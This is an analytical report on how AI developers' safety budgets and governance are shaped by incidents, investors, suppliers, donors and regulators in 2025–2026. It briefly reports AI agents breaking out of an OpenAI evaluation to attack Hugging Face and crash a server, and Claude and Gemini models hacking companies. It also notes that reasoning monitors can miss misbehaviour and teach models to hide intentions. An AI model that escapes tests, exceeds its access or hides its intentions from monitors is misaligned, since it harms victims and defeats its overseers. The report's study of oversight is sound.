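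OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. Software now reads the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before it acts, looks for suspicious patterns in the model's internal state, and passes anything worrying to an automated investigator, which can alert staff. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and it stops the run if staff cannot clear the problem in that time. OpenAI's earlier research found that this kind of monitoring misses some misbehaviour and can teach a model to hide its intentions.

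OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes about 20 percent as much compute as the monitored models use when they run (inference compute). This figure is unrelated to the 20 percent it promised in 2023. If monitored models use 10 of a developer's 100 units of compute, monitoring takes 2 units, and if they use 40, it takes 8. OpenAI did not disclose how much of its compute it monitors, so outsiders can't convert the figure into a share of the whole budget. The amount will also rise and fall with the amount of monitored work, so OpenAI could report a growing safety budget simply because it was running more powerful models more often.

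There is fairly strong evidence that the two events in July and August caused these changes. OpenAI gave them as its reasons, the changes followed within weeks, and closer monitoring of models that use tools is an obvious response to models that broke out of a test. But an incident doesn't automatically lead to a pause. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude had hacked three organisations, and in August it argued that its safeguards were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. OpenAI also had the problem of Astra, which may explain some of the difference.

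Exposure by outsiders probably helped too, though this is harder to establish. Hugging Face had found the intrusion itself, so OpenAI could hardly have dealt with it in private. Google reported in September that its Gemini models had broken into three companies in May, but it did so only after the Wall Street Journal made enquiries. A victim or a journalist can evidently force a company to disclose an incident. However, KTVU's account mentions no resulting increase in Google's safety spending.

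Staff may also have influenced OpenAI. The Next Web, citing Axios, reports that the company's head of ethics and several senior alignment researchers had recently left. Their departures might have added to the pressure for a pause, but they also took expertise away from safety work while its computing bill was rising. Staff influence is clearer in OpenAI's decision on 28 September to halt the release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which KTVU attributes to safety concerns raised by the company's researchers. Like a project veto, the halt need not have increased the safety budget.

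There is much less reason to credit investors or governments. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public and did not expect a profit until at least 2030, so investors had reason to dislike a pause and monitoring costs that the company said it would not pass on to customers. AI companies had signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which urged governments to help build tools for slowing automated AI research, but the letter did not oblige OpenAI to spend more in August. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom thought the company's effort was genuine, but expected its strength and duration to depend on market pressure and on how hard it proves to check that a model is safe.

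### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic also decided to slow down. On November 30, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would start training its next frontier model in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. It was moving more than 100 additional employees, including some senior technical leaders, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that dozens had already moved, mainly from teams that train and run the company's models.

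Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The latest transfer therefore involved about 2 percent of its workforce, and a larger share of its technical staff. People who train models can also move with less disruption during a delay, because the run they would have worked on hasn't begun. The increase may be temporary if they return to their old teams in January.

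Some safety work would make commercial sense even without concern for public safety. Anthropic set up restricted computing clusters to stop thieves from copying its models, and it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. A stolen model could endanger the public, but the theft would also seriously harm the company that paid to build it. An outsider who demanded better security might therefore get work that Anthropic was going to do anyway.

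Other measures have more clearly held back Anthropic's work. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* reports that the company postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited its own use of one while testing continued. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a newly trained model to help build a more capable one. Smaller research projects are continuing. The reports don't cover what Anthropic is doing with the chips it had reserved for the delayed run, so its safety compute may have risen a lot or hardly at all.

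Amodei said that no safety or security incident, nor any credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. He described it as a precaution to meet a higher standard. Even if no new incident led directly to the delay, the earlier break-ins could have persuaded Anthropic to raise its standard. A chief executive also has an interest in presenting a costly decision as voluntary. Outsiders know only the order of events, which isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

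Anthropic began trading on the stock market on 19 November after raising $81 billion, and Amodei announced the delay eleven days later. Investors may nevertheless have known about it when they bought the shares, because the October prospectus had disclosed a delay in training a powerful model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). If this was the same delay, their purchases would show that they tolerated extra safety work, but not that they demanded it. Anthropic's draft prospectus had described a steady stream of new models as necessary to remain competitive, so a six-week delay was not an obvious way to please shareholders.

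Public and staff pressure had been building since September, when an Anthropic employee, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Within days, Amodei published an essay calling for regulation and a slower pace across the industry. Ghaffary reports that President Trump dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax" and rejected new rules. The federal government was therefore unlikely to have pressed for the delay, although Anthropic may have hoped that acting first would strengthen its case for legislation.

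Competition may have mattered more. According to thezvi, Anthropic made clear in its October prospectus that it would not slow down alone, yet a month later Amodei announced a delay that did not depend on anyone else. By then OpenAI had halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which would have made waiting less of a competitive disadvantage. Amodei called the six-week delay substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. He also said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. If Anthropic does start training then, repeating the July compute measurement would help show whether any of safety's gains lasted.

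## What can investors and computing suppliers demand?

Investors paid $81.3 billion for Anthropic's shares in November 2026 and got almost no say in how the company spends its money. The shares sold for $83 each, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that Anthropic offered 980 million shares and that the banks running the sale had an option on 147 million more, worth $12.2 billion.

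Anthropic originally planned to offer 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. Orders already covered that whole offer, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Nvidia, Microsoft i Google stawiają na Anthropica. Nadchodzi gigantyczny debiut na giełdzie*. If one buyer had insisted on a bigger safety budget, Anthropic could have sold to another.

### The tools investors normally have

An investor who wants to influence a company's spending can usually try one of these:

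- A board seat gives the investor's representative a vote on the budget and access to internal figures.
- A consent right means the company needs the investor's approval for certain decisions, such as taking on a large debt. In principle, cutting the safety budget could be one of them.
- Staged payments let the investor hold back part of the money until the company meets a target.
- Loan conditions let a lender demand early repayment if the borrower breaks a promise, for example to keep a minimum amount of cash.
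- Exit means selling the shares. If enough investors sell, the price falls, and the company gets less for any new shares it issues.

Amazon has few of these tools at Anthropic. It has invested $13 billion since 2023, but it has no votes, no board seat and no right to send an observer to board meetings, and it may not own more than 12 percent of the company, according to Mint's *Explained*. It does have staged payments. Amazon has agreed to provide up to $15 billion of financing in instalments of $5 billion, and Anthropic must reach a computing-capacity milestone to get each one. This gives Anthropic a reason to add chips, regardless of how it uses them.

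SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, used staged payments to push for a change in OpenAI's structure. In March 2025 it agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion, which would shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI did not reorganise its for-profit business by the end of the year. OpenAI completed the reorganisation that October. It had its own reasons to reorganise, including wanting to raise more money later, so SoftBank's condition may not have been decisive.

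Companies that finance chips set conditions too. According to The Information, Broadcom, which designs chips for OpenAI, would pay to produce them only if Microsoft agreed to buy about 40 percent. Broadcom wanted to be sure someone would pay for the chips.

None of these terms requires a developer to spend anything on safety. A private contract could include such a requirement without outsiders knowing. But US law requires companies selling shares to the public to disclose their important contracts, so a large safety-spending requirement at Anthropic would probably have become public. OpenAI has not yet published a prospectus, so a similar requirement there could more easily have gone unnoticed.

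Investors can more easily sell their shares, but threatening to do so is weak just after a company has raised money. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other companies agreed to buy $26 billion of non-voting Anthropic shares at the offer price. Rzeczpospolita reports that they did not have to promise the banks to hold the shares for a minimum period. If they sold next month, Anthropic would still have the $26 billion. Any fall in the share price would hurt it mainly by reducing what it could raise in its next share sale or the value of its employees' shares.

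### Who can outvote whom at Anthropic

Anthropic has five classes of shares, which separate ownership from control. Anthropic describes them in its prospectus as follows:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other ordinary shareholders | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Google and Amazon | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
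| F | A company owned by seven founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The single Class F share always carries 50.1 percent of the general vote, however many new shares Anthropic issues, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. The seven founders vote among themselves on how to use it, so any four can decide, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes. Based on the list in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, they also own about 1.7 billion ordinary shares, roughly an eighth of the company.

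The founders' majority lets them decide shareholder proposals generally, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. With 50.1 percent of the vote, they could defeat a proposal to halve or double the safety budget even if every other shareholder supported it.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has more power than any investor, but only over who sits on the board. It is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. They can replace a majority of the directors, but NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that they can't directly dismiss the chief executive. They also don't set the company's strategy. To raise the safety budget against the founders' wishes, the trustees would have to appoint directors willing to insist on it, and those directors would have to get the managers to comply or replace them.

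The trust may not have the final say even over its own powers. thezvi reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust, and sees the trust as serving good corporate governance more than AI safety. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, it is unclear what would happen if the trustees lost faith in the founders and tried to change the company's course.

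The founders' control can end, but probably not soon. Under the final prospectus, as Libnanews describes it, a 450-day countdown begins after there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 days, so the whole process takes about a year and a half. The Los Angeles Times reported a period of about three years for the October version. Once the countdown ends, Class A shareholders would control the general vote, but the trust would still choose most of the directors.

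Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against its stated purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Under Delaware law, shareholders with $2 million of shares in a listed company of this kind can sue if they think the directors have failed to do so. But judges give well-informed directors without a conflict of interest wide discretion, so a lawsuit is unlikely to raise or lower the safety budget.

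### Withholding money from a company that has plenty

The strength of a funder's threat to withhold money also depends on how badly the company needs it. By 30 June 2026, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion in total. According to the filing that thezvi quotes, it still had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, a total of $131.7 billion, or 93 percent of what it had raised.

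If an investor had threatened to withhold $10 billion that summer unless Anthropic spent more on safety, Anthropic could have refused without changing its plans, because the sum was less than 8 percent of its reserves. The share sale would have weakened the threat further. It was due to raise about $117 billion after costs, including $26 billion from business partners, if the banks used their whole option, according to Protos' *LIVE* (2026). Added to the June reserves, that makes roughly $249 billion, of which $10 billion is 4 percent.

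The threat would become serious if revenue fell. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity. At the end of October, Anthropic's revenue was running at about $81 billion a year, according to Rzeczpospolita. If it stayed there, Anthropic would be short by $22 billion a year before paying its staff. If it halved, the shortfall would be about $63 billion a year, and $249 billion would cover that for four years. Managers would start looking for new money well before it ran out, and investors could then ask for much more in return, and might well want cuts.

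### How much has Anthropic promised its suppliers?

News reports have given very different totals for Anthropic's computing commitments. The best known comes from a confidential draft of the prospectus, which Reuters described in September in *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* (CNA). *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* (UA.News, 2026) repeats Fortune's count, and *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (IBTimes UK, 2026) repeats MarketWatch's. Anthropic published its own total in November. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports the first version, and *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (Observer, 2026) reports an update eight days later.

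| Total | Reported by | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| About $450 billion | thezvi | Cloud computing agreements over 7 to 10 years |
| At least $518 billion | CNA | Deals with six partners over a decade |
| $542–567 billion | UA.News | $417 billion of agreements, plus capacity reserved for 2028–2031 |
| Up to $807 billion | IBTimes UK | Firm commitments and possible spending together |
| $895.4 billion | Rijo | Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases, filed 2 November |
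| $900.9 billion | Observer | The same, filed 10 November |

The $518 billion consists of $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $31.4 billion for Microsoft, $161.2 billion for equipment leases related to Broadcom, up to $84.5 billion for Elon Musk's xAI (part of SpaceX) and about $20 billion for the chip designer AMD. Anthropic can cancel most of the xAI deal with 90 days' notice. Without xAI and AMD, the total is about $414 billion, or 80 percent of the full amount, which matches the share that CNA reports as non-cancellable or payable regardless of use.

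The later totals are higher partly because Anthropic kept signing contracts. Its deals with SpaceX grew to as much as $120.5 billion by October, and its commitment to Google's cloud rose to $121.3 billion. The November totals also include payments as late as 2045. They are the best available because they come from the company and are the most recent. However, the $895.4 billion excludes $150 billion to $175 billion of possible payments under deals with no fixed amount, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026).

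Much of this money isn't due for years. Observer reports that Anthropic must pay $70.7 billion, about 8 percent of the total, in the year to September 2027.

### Why long contracts create pressure for revenue

Anthropic must pay for most of this capacity even if it doesn't use it. If it spends less with Google or Amazon than it promised, it has to pay them the difference. A fall in revenue would therefore leave less money for everything else in the budget.

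Suppose a developer has revenue of $100 million a year. It spends $60 million on chips and $30 million on everything else, including $5 million on safety researchers, which leaves a profit of $10 million. If revenue falls to $80 million, it loses $10 million. It could give up some chips if its contracts let it cancel. Otherwise, it would have to cut the other $30 million by a third to break even. Safety researchers would be an obvious target because they bring in little revenue directly.

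The effect on safety compute could be the opposite, because a developer that has paid for chips and can't find customers for them can use them for safety research at almost no extra cost. But Anthropic currently has more customers than it can serve. Rijo reports that Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute on short-term contracts in the third quarter, at a much higher price than it pays under long-term ones. These purchases were one of the main reasons its operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter became a loss of $567 million in the third. A developer that suddenly needed more chips for safety would have to pay the same high price or take them from other work.

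### What a supplier could do by withholding chips

When chips are scarce, suppliers can make a stronger threat than investors can, because investors' money is interchangeable, while a developer may be unable to replace a large block of chips in time.

Suppose a supplier provides 20 of a developer's 100 units of compute at $1 million each, and threatens to withdraw them unless the developer does more security testing. If the developer can rent replacements for $1.5 million each, refusing costs it $10 million, so the supplier can't demand testing that costs more than that. If the developer can find only 10 replacements, and each missing unit would have earned it a profit of $2 million, refusing costs it $5 million in higher rent and $20 million in lost profit. The supplier can then demand testing that costs up to $25 million.

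In the draft that CNA describes, Anthropic warns investors that its business could suffer if suppliers cut off its compute, raised the price or ended the contracts. Google, Amazon and Microsoft also help sell its models, and relationships with their cloud businesses brought in 48 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Mint. In a dispute with one of them, Anthropic could therefore lose customers as well as compute.

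However, existing contracts limit what suppliers can do. Neither side can cancel the Broadcom leases unless the other defaults. A supplier would have the most leverage when a developer is negotiating for new capacity, which happens often in a fast-growing industry. Anthropic has also reduced its dependence on any one supplier by running its models on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. UA.News reports that Anthropic has built software to distribute work among these chips.

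Suppliers also have good reasons not to make the threat. Anthropic and OpenAI account for about half of the $2 trillion in unfilled orders at Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, according to The Decoder's *anthropic commits 200 billion to google cloud over five years*. A cloud company that turned one of them away would lose a huge customer and might have to explain empty new data centres to its shareholders. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026) points out that suppliers still have to build or buy the capacity they have promised.

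Outsiders would also struggle to judge a supplier's motives when it competes with the developer. Google could demand extra safety tests from Anthropic because it was worried about a model, or because a delay would help its own Gemini models. Competition authorities might look into such a demand. A demand for better security would be easier to justify, since a break-in at the developer could also put the supplier's data centres at risk.

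### How OpenAI's staff and investors reversed a board decision

OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 shows that people without votes can defeat a board. On 17 November, four of the company's six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The directors sat on the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI, and investors had no right to appoint or remove them. Microsoft, the largest investor, had committed about $13 billion but had no board seat.

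Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computing power and offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

The employees probably had the most influence, because the company would have been worth little without them. But Microsoft's offer made their threat to leave believable, because they could expect to keep working together with plenty of chips and good pay. They also had money at stake, since Altman's removal put in doubt a planned sale of their shares to investors, which valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

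It is less clear that this was a defeat for safety. A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that the directors had dismissed Altman because they no longer trusted him, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Still, the crisis may have hurt the safety budget, since Kahn's sources said the Superalignment team's shortage of chips got worse.

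Anthropic's trust could face the same problem. Suppose it appointed directors who ordered the company to move a quarter of its research compute to safety, and the founders refused. The founders and most of the staff could threaten to leave for a company with enough chips to employ them. Many Anthropic employees care about safety and might side with the trust, but the trust's legal powers alone wouldn't decide the outcome.

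### When a parent company sets the budget

Google DeepMind has no outside investors. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, decides how much money and computing power the laboratory gets. DeepMind's leaders spent years asking for a more independent legal structure, partly because they thought no single company should control powerful AI. Google ended the talks in 2021, according to a Wall Street Journal report that year.

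Alphabet could therefore double DeepMind's safety budget without asking anyone, or cut it to free resources for something more profitable, such as renting chips to Anthropic. Outsiders who want to influence that decision have to pressure Alphabet, where safety research is a small part of a very large business and co-founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold just over half of the votes.

Shareholders of listed companies like Alphabet can propose resolutions for a vote at the annual meeting. US rules let a company exclude a proposal that interferes with its ordinary business or tries to micromanage it. A company could probably exclude a resolution requiring 10 percent of compute to go to safety on those grounds. Shareholders usually ask for a report or closer board oversight instead, and the vote is normally only advisory, even if a majority is in favour.

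Shareholder resolutions on AI have attracted some support, but the best-known ones have failed. In December 2023, about a fifth of the votes at Microsoft backed a request for a report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation. A proposal at Apple on the company's use of AI won about 37 percent of the vote in February 2024. Similar requests for misinformation reports at Alphabet and Meta got roughly a sixth of the votes later that year. None of these resolutions covered how much the company spent on making its models safe.

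The results at Alphabet and Meta understate support among outside shareholders. If Page and Brin cast 51 percent of Alphabet's votes against the proposal, the sixth of all votes in favour amounts to about a third of everyone else's votes. Mark Zuckerberg controls about 60 percent of the votes at Meta, so the same result there would mean that around two fifths of the other votes were in favour. Companies sometimes respond to that level of discontent, but they aren't required to.

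Companies can also block shareholder resolutions more easily than before. For the year from October 2025, staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission stopped reviewing most companies' requests to leave out resolutions. Companies could largely decide for themselves whether they had a good reason to leave one out, and shareholders who disagreed might have to go to court.

### Do investors want more safety or less?

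Investors have a financial reason to want some safety spending, because even a small reduction in risk can justify a large budget when so much value is at stake. Suppose an accident would halve the value of a developer worth $1 trillion. If spending another $1 billion on safety made that accident 0.2 percentage points less likely, it would save shareholders $1 billion on average, enough to cover the cost.

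But shareholders can't lose more than they invested, so they have no financial reason to pay to prevent harm beyond that amount. As thezvi observes, Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically in the most extreme case, human extinction. An investor choosing between them can therefore ignore that possibility.

Safety work can also reduce revenue immediately. Anthropic disclosed that about 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers it eventually found to be breaking its rules, according to Protos. That is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion of its $33.2 billion in revenue over nine months. If Anthropic had caught all of these customers right away, it would have lost that income, while much of the benefit would have gone to the people they might have harmed. The Los Angeles Times argues that Anthropic's high valuation depends on continued rapid growth, which gives shareholders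 a reason to resent such losses.

The conditions that investors are known to have set better support the view that they press for growth. Amazon tied its investment to computing capacity and SoftBank tied its own to a structure that suited investors, and neither had to oppose safety to do so.

Axios suggested in *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (June 2026) that Anthropic's duty to consider the public as well as its shareholders might put off some investors. Yet the shares rose well above their offer price on the first day. Buyers evidently thought the duty was compatible with large profits or wouldn't cost much.

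A funder who wanted more safety work could copy Amazon's method and release each instalment only after independent evaluators confirm how much research compute went to safety. Anthropic already plans to let outside evaluators monitor that figure, so the check would take little extra work. But as long as Anthropic has so much cash, the funder would probably have to offer something in return, such as a lower interest rate.

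## What can donors, foundations and charity regulators demand?

In 2017 a donor got a seat on OpenAI's board for $30 million, whereas Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic without getting a board seat. OpenAI was a small charity at the time, and a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the company. That makes OpenAI the best case for studying what donors and charity regulators can demand.

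### What Open Philanthropy got for its money

The donor was Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that had made the risks of advanced AI one of its priorities. Open Philanthropy (2017) said it would pay OpenAI $10 million a year for three years. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee the company's work on safety and governance.

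OpenAI first asked for money for safety research. Open Philanthropy proposed general support instead, which OpenAI could spend on anything. Open Philanthropy expected to achieve more through the partnership than through the work its money funded. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to press for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research.

OpenAI spent roughly $30 million in 2017, according to its tax return, so Open Philanthropy's $10 million a year was about a third of OpenAI's budget. Earmarking that much for safety might have raised safety spending, because OpenAI would probably have spent less than that on safety otherwise. Open Philanthropy went without an earmark in exchange for a say in everything OpenAI did.

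OpenAI may not have needed Open Philanthropy's grant, since its founding backers had announced $1 billion in pledges. Hoffman (2017) suggested in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that OpenAI's real gain was the endorsement of a leading safety funder. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

The same $30 million would now cover a little over three hours of OpenAI's costs. The company had revenue of $10 billion and an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to press reports collected in *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), so its costs were about $20.9 billion. At that rate, a donor would have to give about $28 billion a year to pay a third of them.

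It is hard to tell what the board seat changed. OpenAI built up its alignment research, which Paul Christiano led from 2017 to 2021. But Christiano already worked at OpenAI when Open Philanthropy made the grant, and he was also a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, so the team might well have grown anyway. Open Philanthropy disclosed that he shared a house with Karnofsky, too. Given these ties, Karnofsky could have influenced OpenAI without paying for a seat.

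Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined that year and was one of the four directors who voted to remove Sam Altman in November 2023. If Open Philanthropy's grant helped her get the seat, its most visible result was a failed attempt to change the company's leadership.

### Why donors usually cannot sue

A donor without a board seat has to rely on the law, which gives donors few rights. Once a gift is complete, the money belongs to the charity. In the United States, the state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, is normally responsible for making sure the charity uses it properly. A charity with thousands of contributors could hardly function if each could sue over its decisions. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the attorney general represents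 a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity".

A donor can, however, write terms into the gift agreement, such as a right to get the money back if the charity breaks the gift's conditions. In California, the attorney general can also authorise a private person to bring a case on the public's behalf.

Elon Musk, who gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years, tested these limits when he sued in 2024, alleging that its leaders "stole a charity" when they built a for-profit business. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that the jury in Oakland took about 90 minutes to decide that he had sued too late. Its verdict was only advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the claims. Musk had missed a three-year time limit and said he would appeal, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

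The case therefore did little to settle what donors can demand. Musk got a three-week trial, so the judge didn't reject his case at the start just because he was a donor. But the court never decided whether his gifts had placed any binding condition on OpenAI, whose lawyers argued that the gifts came with no commitment to remain a nonprofit.

A win would not have given Musk control of OpenAI's safety budget either. He wanted the court to make OpenAI pay more than $130 billion to its nonprofit arm, remove Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, and undo its restructuring. Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* describes the judge as deeply hesitant to undo work the attorneys general had done. A donor who cares about safety spending would do better to put the amount in a written contract and check every year that OpenAI has spent it.

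### What the attorneys general obtained

The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, had much more leverage than Musk. OpenAI planned to end its nonprofit's control of the business, but in 2025 it agreed to keep the nonprofit in charge after Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California pressed it to change the plan. That October they let the restructuring go ahead in return for a list of commitments, and Bonta then told Fortune (2025) that his office would "not be in court opposing" it.

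OpenAI badly wanted to avoid a court fight. A lawsuit could easily have outlasted SoftBank's deadline for the reorganisation, with $20 billion at stake.

The restructuring left the OpenAI Foundation in control of OpenAI Group, the for-profit company that builds the models. The Foundation received a 26 percent stake in the company, worth about $130 billion at the time. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that criticised the restructuring, estimates that the stake was worth between $190 billion and $221.5 billion after OpenAI raised more money in March 2026. The lower figure assumes that the new shares diluted the Foundation's holding to 22.3 percent.

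The Foundation's control comes from a special class of shares, which lets it appoint and remove all of the company's directors. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose only a majority. The Foundation's own board has a Safety and Security Committee, and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI sets out what each of them can do:

| Power | Who holds it | Could it change the safety budget? |
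|---|---|---|
| Appoint and remove the company's directors | Foundation | Yes, by choosing directors who would spend more or less |
| Approve company actions relating to safety and security | Committee | Perhaps, if a budget cut counts as such an action |
| Require safeguards or halt a release | Committee | Only by the cost of the safeguards or extra tests |
| Obtain staff, technology and support from the company free of charge | Foundation | Perhaps, if it used them for safety work |
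| Block a change of mission or a sale of the company | Foundation | No |

Neither state's agreement requires OpenAI to spend a set amount or share of its money on safety. The committee's power to require safeguards comes closest to an order to spend money. For example, it could block a model's release until OpenAI had monitored all internal use of the model for a month. OpenAI would have to find the chips and staff for this, but it could take them from other safety work and leave its total safety spending unchanged.

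The right to approve safety actions could go further if it covers budgets, because the committee could then reject a plan to halve the alignment team. The details are in a contract between the Foundation and the company, but Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not published it or explained which decisions count as "safety and security".

The right to free resources is potentially even stronger. The company must supply what the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and the Foundation's board decides the amount if the two disagree. The Foundation could try to use this right to run a large safety research programme with the company's models and employees, but it has shown no sign of wanting to. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in Musk's case that the company "ensures safety" and that the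 nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization".

The attorneys general also obtained a rule that the company's directors, when deciding on safety and security, may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This matters for the Foundation too, because most of its wealth is in OpenAI shares. If its stake is worth $190 billion, a safety measure that reduces the company's value by 1 percent costs the Foundation $1.9 billion. Without the rule, its directors could argue for a smaller safety budget on the grounds that a richer charity can do more good.

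The committee already had some of these powers before the agreement with the California Attorney General. OpenAI created it in May 2024 to make recommendations. That September, Altman left the committee and it gained the authority to delay launches, Fortune (2024) reported. The agreement refers back to these existing powers and also makes them harder to remove, since OpenAI must now give notice of any material change.

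### Did the committee use its powers?

When the attorneys general approved the restructuring, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory". He saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

There is now some evidence that it can. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally requested a delay to a model. He said it had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review, and that the company had not pushed back. These requests may have led to more testing, but Kolter's testimony doesn't show how much more, or whether OpenAI took staff from other safety projects to do it.

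The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a harder test. According to Not For Private Gain, on 27 June OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity by the company's agents to a security evaluation, but advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests three days later, and the attack followed within a week.

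The committee's power to halt releases would not have helped, because the agents escaped during testing. Its right to approve safety practices might have covered the decision to resume, but only if somebody had told it what was happening. OpenAI has not said whether anybody did, though it said the committee would oversee the investigation afterwards.

No clear public evidence shows that the committee ordered OpenAI's later slowdowns. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the August pause as the company's own decision, as does OpenAI's account of restarting the largest run on 28 August. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI's head of safety systems explained the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra in September. The committee may have pushed for any of these steps in private,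 and managers may have acted earlier because they knew it could overrule them.

The committee probably knows too little to use its powers fully. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have dedicated staff to help them oversee the company. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, that leaves them with formal authority, while the managers who report to them hold much of the real authority. Asking for more data before approving a model helps only with decisions that reach the committee.

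The two boards also overlap heavily. Until September 2026, Kolter was the only one of the Foundation's ten directors who did not also sit on the company's board. The OpenAI Foundation then appointed Christiano to its board and to the committee, but he is only a non-voting observer at the company. He brings the technical knowledge that part-time overseers often lack. But nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sit on the company's board, so they would be overruling themselves if they voted to reverse its decisions.

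### How a charity regulator enforces a promise

California's agreement gives Bonta's office several ways to monitor OpenAI. Senior managers must be available to meet his staff every quarter, and members of one of the Foundation's committees must be available twice a year. The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. OpenAI must give 21 days' notice before changing its mission or who controls the company. Bonta can hire experts to examine those changes at the Foundation's expense, but the agreement doesn't provide for such experts to check routine safety work.

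If OpenAI breaks a commitment, the attorney general can take it to a state court in San Francisco. A breach would be easy to prove if the company released a model after the committee had ordered a halt, because a judge could compare the order with the release date. A cut in safety spending would be far harder to challenge. If OpenAI moved a fifth of its safety researchers to product work, for example, the attorney general would have to show that the directors had put investors' interests first or had bypassed the committee. OpenAI could reply that better products served its mission, and the judge would have no required safety budget to enforce.

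The attorneys general also had more leverage before they approved the restructuring. In 2025 OpenAI needed them not to challenge it in court, but now they have to win in court to enforce their demands. They could regain some leverage if OpenAI needs their cooperation again, perhaps over changes to the Foundation's rights when OpenAI sells shares to the public. The agreement lasts until both sides agree in writing to end it.

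California may already be testing its authority. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of OpenAI's first year under the agreement, reports that the state attorney general's office has announced an investigation into the Hugging Face attack. The investigation could force OpenAI to disclose what the committee knew, which might improve its oversight even without a lawsuit.

### Paying researchers outside the company

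Donors can avoid many of these problems by funding safety research outside AI developers. In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $3.75 million over three years to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI under control, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*. This was an eighth the size of its grant to OpenAI. A donor can choose a group that does only safety research, stop funding it if the work is poor, and let the researchers publish findings that a developer might prefer to keep quiet.

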